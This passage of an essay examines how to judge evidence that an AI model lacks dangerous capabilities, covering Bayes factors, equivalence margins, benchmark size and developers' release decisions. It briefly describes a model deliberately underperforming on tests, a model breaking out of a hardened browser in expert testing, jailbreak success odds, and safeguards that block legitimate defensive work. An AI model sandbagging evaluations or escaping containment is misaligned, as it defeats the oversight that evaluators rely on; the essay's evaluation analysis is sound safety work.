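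A small enough trial will almost always find no significant uplift. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues make this point in *Replication of null results* (2024) about researchers who claim to have confirmed an earlier null result. Suppose an AI developer tests ten people with a model and ten without, and the model triples the success rate from 6.6% to about 20%. The result will be non-significant about 94% of the time. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have 90% power to detect a doubling from 6.6%.

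### Testing for exactly equal rates

Jeffreys's 1935 test for equal proportions measures support for the null hypothesis itself. It puts a uniform prior on the success rate if both groups share one, and independent uniform priors on the two rates if they differ.

If the rates are equal, every total from 0 to 153 finishers is equally likely, so the probability of nine is 1/154. The probability that four of the nine are in the group with models is then 25.1%. If the rates are independent, every pair of counts is equally likely, and there are 78 × 77 pairs. The Bayes factor in favour of equal rates is therefore

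(78 × 77/154) × 0.251 = 39 × 0.251 ≈ 9.8.

If the probability of no uplift starts at 50%, this raises it to 91%. That seems far too large an increase for a trial that nine people finished.

As in earlier sections, the result favours the null because the alternative is vague. With independent uniform priors on the two groups' rates, the average difference between them is 33 percentage points, and the probability that it is below 5 points is only about 10%. After seeing 5 of 76 people finish without a model, an evaluator with these priors would still consider every number of finishers from 0 to 77 equally likely in the other group, so the observed four has a probability of 1.3%. If the rates are equal, the first group's result makes a low count likely in the second, and four has a probability of 12.5%. Most of the factor of 9.8 therefore comes from both rates being low, as expected for a hard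 task.

In an extreme case from *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021), nobody succeeds in either of two groups of 100, and the uniform priors yield a Bayes factor of 50.75 in favour of equal rates. An uplift trial with that result would show only that the task was too hard for everyone in both groups.

Dablander and colleagues recommend putting the prior on the log odds ratio instead. The odds ratio is the odds of success with the model divided by the odds without it, and its logarithm is zero when the success rates are equal. A normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 95% chance that the model multiplies the odds by between one seventh and seven. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that range is 0.38 to 2.7. Under these priors, a low success rate in one group makes a low rate likely in the other. For two groups of 100 with no successes,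 they get a Bayes factor of only 1.40.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, the log odds ratio is −0.25 with a standard error of 0.69. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical result in which 10 of the 77 people with access to models finished, about twice the internet group's rate.

| Prior if the rates differ | Bayes factor for equal rates | Probability of equal rates, starting from 50% | Bayes factor if 10 of 77 had finished |
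|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform | 9.8 | 91% | 3.6 |
| Log odds ratio, standard deviation 1 | 1.7 | 63% | 1.1 |
| Log odds ratio, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 0.9 |

With uniform priors, the test would have favoured "no uplift" by 3.6 to 1 even if the models had doubled the success rate. With the other two priors, the odds would have been about even. Those two priors also give equal weight to help and harm, whereas a safety evaluator is interested only in help. If the prior with a standard deviation of 1 is restricted to odds ratios above 1, the actual result favours no effect by about 2.2 to 1, which is still weak evidence.

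The choice of prior also affects how strongly null results in medicine support the absence of an effect. Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, applied a default Bayesian test to 43 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found, on average, strong evidence that the treatments had no effect. Dablander and colleagues reanalysed 39 of these results with a prior on the log odds ratio, and the median Bayes factor in favour of no effect fell from 12.3 to 4.8. The two analyses differed most for outcomes that were very rare or very common.

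As with any claim of no uplift, the hypothesis that the rates are exactly equal only approximates the hypothesis that their difference is negligible. By Berger and Delampady's condition, a difference is negligible here if the odds ratio is between about 0.84 and 1.19.

### Intervals and stated margins

The 95% interval for the main outcome's risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to about two and a half times the internet group's rate. In percentage points, the interval runs from 9.9 below the internet group to 6.9 above it.

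An equivalence test turns such an interval into a decision, using the same logic as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test of a success rate against a threshold. The researcher states a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter, and checks whether the data rule out an uplift that large. The full test also checks that the model does not make people perform much worse, but a safety evaluator can omit that check. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) discusses equivalence tests and Bayes factors as ways to analyse results that researchers often misread as showing no effect.

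The table applies this test to the main outcome, with a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the uplift to be below the margin.

| Margin | Upper limit from the trial | Is the uplift below the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 5.4 points | Not shown |
| 10 percentage points | 5.4 points | Yes |
| Twice the success rate | 2.2 times | Not shown |
| Three times the success rate | 2.2 times | Yes |

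With a margin of 10 percentage points, a rise from 6.6% to 16.6% would count as negligible, even though the new rate is two and a half times the original. The scale also affects what the trial rules out. Hong and colleagues planned for a gain of 21.6 points and a 2.1-fold rise in the success rate. The trial clearly rules out a gain of that many points, but does not quite rule out a 2.1-fold rise.

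Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because anyone who has seen an upper limit of 5.4 points can choose a margin of 6 and pass. The margin also affects how large the trial must be. If a model has no effect and 6.6% of people succeed without it, a trial needs about 500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate.

### The pooled estimate of 1.4

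Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model, which they chose after seeing the data. It lets results on one task inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in people's skill. For a "typical" task of this kind, it estimates that access to the models multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end happens to match that of the interval for the main outcome.)

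The pooled estimate for the core tasks together is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because pooling draws on tasks where the group with models did better. Pooling is reasonable if the models help about equally with all the tasks, but people struggled to get correct advice on the second core task, so the effect may well vary between tasks.

The pooled model gives an 85.5% probability that the ratio for a typical task is above 1. This figure only compares help with harm, because the model's continuous prior gives zero probability to a ratio of exactly 1. An evaluator whose prior gave some probability to exactly no effect would get a lower probability of uplift.

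People with models also got further through the tasks. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of them completed the step, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The 21 results are not independent, because the same people went through the steps in order and anyone who stopped early missed all the later ones. Still, they are evidence of a modest benefit that the count of finishers could not detect, and they make "no uplift at all" harder to believe.

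### Later models and other users

The trial's estimates are for people who used the models available in mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the second core task, which begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that, in their last attempt, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

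Bad advice may therefore explain part of the low success rate, and the next model could give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle poorly written prompts better. If the other 31 people who requested materials had also had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This probably overestimates the effect of better planning alone, because people who found a workable plan despite bad advice were probably more able than the rest. Only a new trial can show whether better advice leads more people to finish.

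The effect also depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and did biology work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that those with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The computer study and the laboratory trial measured different outcomes, so their results do not conflict, even though 4.16 is above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. The computer study also had few participants. Ten people without a scientific background did many of the tasks over two months, and another 47 typically did one each. Answers from the same person are correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of answers from different people.

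Experts could gain more or less from a model than novices do. Hong and colleagues suggest that someone with training can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which would make the same model more useful to them. But an expert may already know what the model would tell them. The trial found no sign that the effect on cell culture depended on prior experience (P = 0.27), but it cannot settle the question because 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques.

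## How much evidence is enough, and who has to provide it?

In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues could reject neither the hypothesis that the models made no difference nor the hypothesis that the models doubled the success rate. A classical test rejects the null hypothesis only if the data would be improbable under it. Weak data are therefore not enough to reject whichever claim the researchers chose as the null, and anyone who disputes that claim has to supply the evidence against it.

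Suppose a model fails 20 attempts at a dangerous task. If the null hypothesis is that the model lacks the capability, failures can't count against it, and the developer releases the model. If the null is that the success rate is at least 1%, 20 failures are too few to reject it, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 20 times in a row 82% of the time. The developer then has to hold the model back or keep testing.

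The usual 5% error limit caps the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. If the null is "no capability", it limits false alarms, but the chance of missing a real capability has no limit unless the evaluator also calculates the test's power. If the null is "at least 1%", it limits the chance of clearing a dangerous model, and the developer bears the risk that the test fails to clear a safe one.

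### Odds and costs

Neither hypothesis is the default in a Bayesian analysis. The burden of proof depends on the prior odds and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability, after testing, that the model is dangerous. Releasing it has an expected cost of P times the cost of a wrong release. Holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − P times the cost of a needless delay. Release is therefore the cheaper choice when

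P / (1 − P) < 1/L,

where L is the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay. If a wrong release is 100 times as costly, P has to be below 1/101, or about 1%.

By Bayes' rule, the test results therefore have to multiply the odds of danger by less than

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds of danger).

The table gives the same requirement as the factor by which the tests have to lower the odds.

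| Probability of danger before testing | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No evidence needed | 1.01 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 11 | 111 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model, because one starts with the prior in the table's top row and the other with the prior in the bottom row. For a negative result to lower the odds of capability a hundredfold, the test can miss no more than one capable model in a hundred.

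The rule allows only two choices, but developers can usually also release the model with safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm, L falls from 100 to 10. With even prior odds, the tests then have to lower the odds that the model has the capability tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The developer needs less evidence that the capability is absent but also needs evidence that the safeguards work.

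### How many prompts would that take?

Kaur derives this rule in a preprint from July 2026 and uses it to calculate how large a safety benchmark has to be. Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can move the odds, within a fixed testing budget, the evidential ceiling of a test. The calculation compares a risky harm rate p with an acceptable rate r × p. A run of n prompts without a harmful output multiplies the odds of the risky rate by

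[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n,

so reaching τ takes about ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r)) prompts. Kaur sets r to 0.5 because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction in harm. With L = 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01, which is the last column of the table.

| Risky rate | Acceptable rate | Prompts to lower the odds tenfold | Prompts to lower them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 | 915 |
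| 0.1% | 0.05% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts, which rules out the bottom row. The largest of the eight benchmarks in Kaur's review has 2,100 questions, which is enough only for the top row.

These numbers assume a run with no harmful outputs, which is very hard to achieve. A model with exactly the acceptable rate of 0.5% would get through 915 prompts without a harmful output only about 1% of the time. A fairer test would use more prompts and allow some harmful outputs. Each harmful output would roughly double the odds that the model has the risky rate, but a result of 15 in 3,000 prompts, which a 0.5% model produces on average, would still lower those odds about a hundredfold overall.

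A single harmful output can be reassuring in this comparison. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the 0.5% rate by nearly 7 to 1. This can happen because Kaur compares two positive rates. If the acceptable rate were exactly zero, one genuine harmful output would show that the model exceeded it.

Passing Kaur's test is therefore not evidence that a model can never do harm, and the required number of prompts changes if zero is one of the hypotheses. Lowering the odds of a 1% rate relative to zero a hundredfold takes 459 clean prompts, about half of Kaur's 915. If the alternative to zero is a whole range of rates, the same reduction takes 99 clean prompts with a uniform prior over those rates and about 6 × 10¹⁹ with a Beta(0.1, 1) prior.

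Kaur also assumes independent prompts and a fixed rule for scoring them, and calls the assumed harm rates "defensible rather than authoritative". The test prompts must also resemble real ones, or a test with no harmful responses doesn't limit how high the harm rate in use could be. Prompts within two well-known benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write.

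### "Cannot rule out"

Developers have had to make these decisions without agreed values for the prior or for L. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 standard, which is meant to make misuse harder and protect the model's weights from theft (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). After uplift trials, expert red-teaming and tests of knowledge about biological weapons, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help the standard guards against.

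Anthropic's policy lets it deploy a model "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed", and the company said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. This makes danger the null hypothesis, which requires deciding how much evidence would rule it out but doesn't require a prior probability.

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that, based on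 internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

By 1 September, OpenAI had direct evidence of the capability, described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the security flaws in that test during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

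Neither announcement states a prior probability or a value for L. This mattered less in September, because the successes left no doubt that Astra could write such exploits, and the remaining judgement was whether they covered "many" well-defended systems. The prior mattered more in August, when "cannot rule out" could have described a probability of 5% or 60%.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends measuring the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it. "Belief" is the evidence for the claim, and "Plausibility" is one minus the evidence against it. If someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars.

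"Cannot rule out" then means that Plausibility is high, whatever the Belief. Lohn's approach shows how much is unknown, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it. A developer who acts on Plausibility treats everything unknown as dangerous, while one who acts on Belief treats it as safe, so choosing between them amounts to choosing a null hypothesis.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts that the limits also block some legitimate defensive work. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20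 times would have an 83% chance of at least one success, so refusals alone would not lower L much. OpenAI also monitors accounts and uses classifiers.

Anthropic reached the opposite kind of conclusion in September 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR's outside review of the public evidence describes a mix of automated tests and tests run by people, and points out how much the judgement depends on the tests run by people. These are slow and expensive, so large samples are unlikely.

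The meaning of the threshold had also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording covered models that assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that could help such a team without being able to replace world-leading specialists could meet the first description and not the second. The prior probability that a model has not crossed the threshold should therefore be higher under the new wording.

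The yes-or-no answer may now matter less. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's policy has since February 2026 put less weight on capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model but thought the process behind the decision "is breaking down".

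A later case concerns what a model would choose to do as well as what it can do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, so a model stays where it is until someone makes the case for moving it.

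### Arguing from inability

OpenAI's new process includes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. One kind, the "inability argument", relies on the model being unable to do serious harm. The 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, quoted by the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, defines it as an argument that a system is unable to cause unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting". That covers far more set-ups than any evaluator can test.

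Barnett and Thiergart think that, in principle, evaluators' failure to find a dangerous capability could show that people trying to misuse the model will probably fail too. The evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding such capabilities, for example because they can use a version without safety training or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. The argument then depends on attackers never getting the weights, so the developer has to show that its security is good enough. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not well-funded states.

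They see no comparable argument for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human knows how to bring out, and it might deliberately do badly on tests.

Developers can also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic, for example, said that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. This saves testing, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. A model that is weaker overall may also still be stronger at one dangerous task.

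### Is proof of absence a fair demand?

The main argument against demanding proof that a capability is absent is that no developer could ever provide it, which follows from Barnett and Thiergart's point about untried prompts and tools. No test result could then affect the decision. If the model were harmless, delaying it would also deprive people of its benefits. Planned Obsolescence cites a related argument from Narayanan and Kapoor that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

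Demanding less evidence, however, can reward weak testing. If a developer only has to report that no test revealed the capability, a developer who wants to release the model benefits from running a small test, which is more likely to miss the capability. The news aggregator gentic.news likewise argues that gaps in measurement push biological risk assessments towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels to correct this.

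The blog Planned Obsolescence describes how the burden of proof shifts in practice. People take a model to be safe if it fails a test, but if it passes, they object that real weapons work is harder, and the developer builds a harder test. The blog suggests agreeing in advance on a test that would justify costly action, such as a large randomised trial in which non-experts with $50,000 each try to make a fairly harmless virus, some with AI help and some without.

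It also asks whether 5% of people succeeding would be enough to justify drastic action, or 50%. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about as many people finished without the models as with them, which suggests that the agreement should be about the difference in completion rates between the groups. The agreement would also have to cover what happens if too few people finish to decide either way.

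The decision rule avoids both problems. It never requires certainty, and it treats a small test as weak evidence, because a short run of failures barely lowers the odds that the model has a small success rate. The developer is the obvious party to provide the evidence, since it has the weights and the version without safeguards, and it will profit from the model. Because of that profit, the developer should not also judge its own tests. Kaur recommends that developers register their tests and decision criteria in advance, and that independent bodies keep secret test sets and check whether each test was good enough to support the claim.

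### What a report of absence should state

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each type of harm. The table below combines the most important entries with the assumptions a Bayesian conclusion requires, using an imaginary test as an example.

| What to state | Imaginary entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot complete this type of attack with tools that users are likely to have |
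| Model and set-up | The version on sale, safeguards off, with the tools and token budget listed |
| Attempts and successes | 300 different tasks, one attempt each, no successes |
| 95% upper bound on the success rate | 1.0%, in this set-up |
| Positive controls | The test revealed the capability in 9 of 10 capable models |
| Prior | 50% that the capability is absent, uniform over success rates above zero |
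| Probability of absence after testing | 85.5% |
| Release without safeguards is justified if | A wrong release is less than 5.9 times as costly as a needless delay |
| What would end the claim | Retraining, fine-tuning or better tools |

With a uniform prior on the test's sensitivity, 9 successes in 10 controls give an average sensitivity of 10/12, or 83%. The 300 failures then lower the odds that the model has the capability by a factor of 5.9. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the test's sensitivity, so the evaluators would learn more from further controls than from another 300 attempts.

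Readers can use the second-to-last row to apply their own view of how bad a wrong release would be compared with a delay. If they think it would be 100 times as bad, this test is not enough, and safeguards would have to prevent about 94% of the harm to make up the difference. A reader with a different prior can multiply it by the same factor of 5.9.

In the template, Kaur also asks evaluators who sample several answers to each prompt to report the number of answers, how strongly they are correlated, and a count of harmful outputs in the same unit as the total. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of harmful outputs and an exact total, and none that reported the correlation. If a harm may be too rare to detect with any feasible number of prompts, Kaur wants developers to say so and name the other evidence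 they are relying on.
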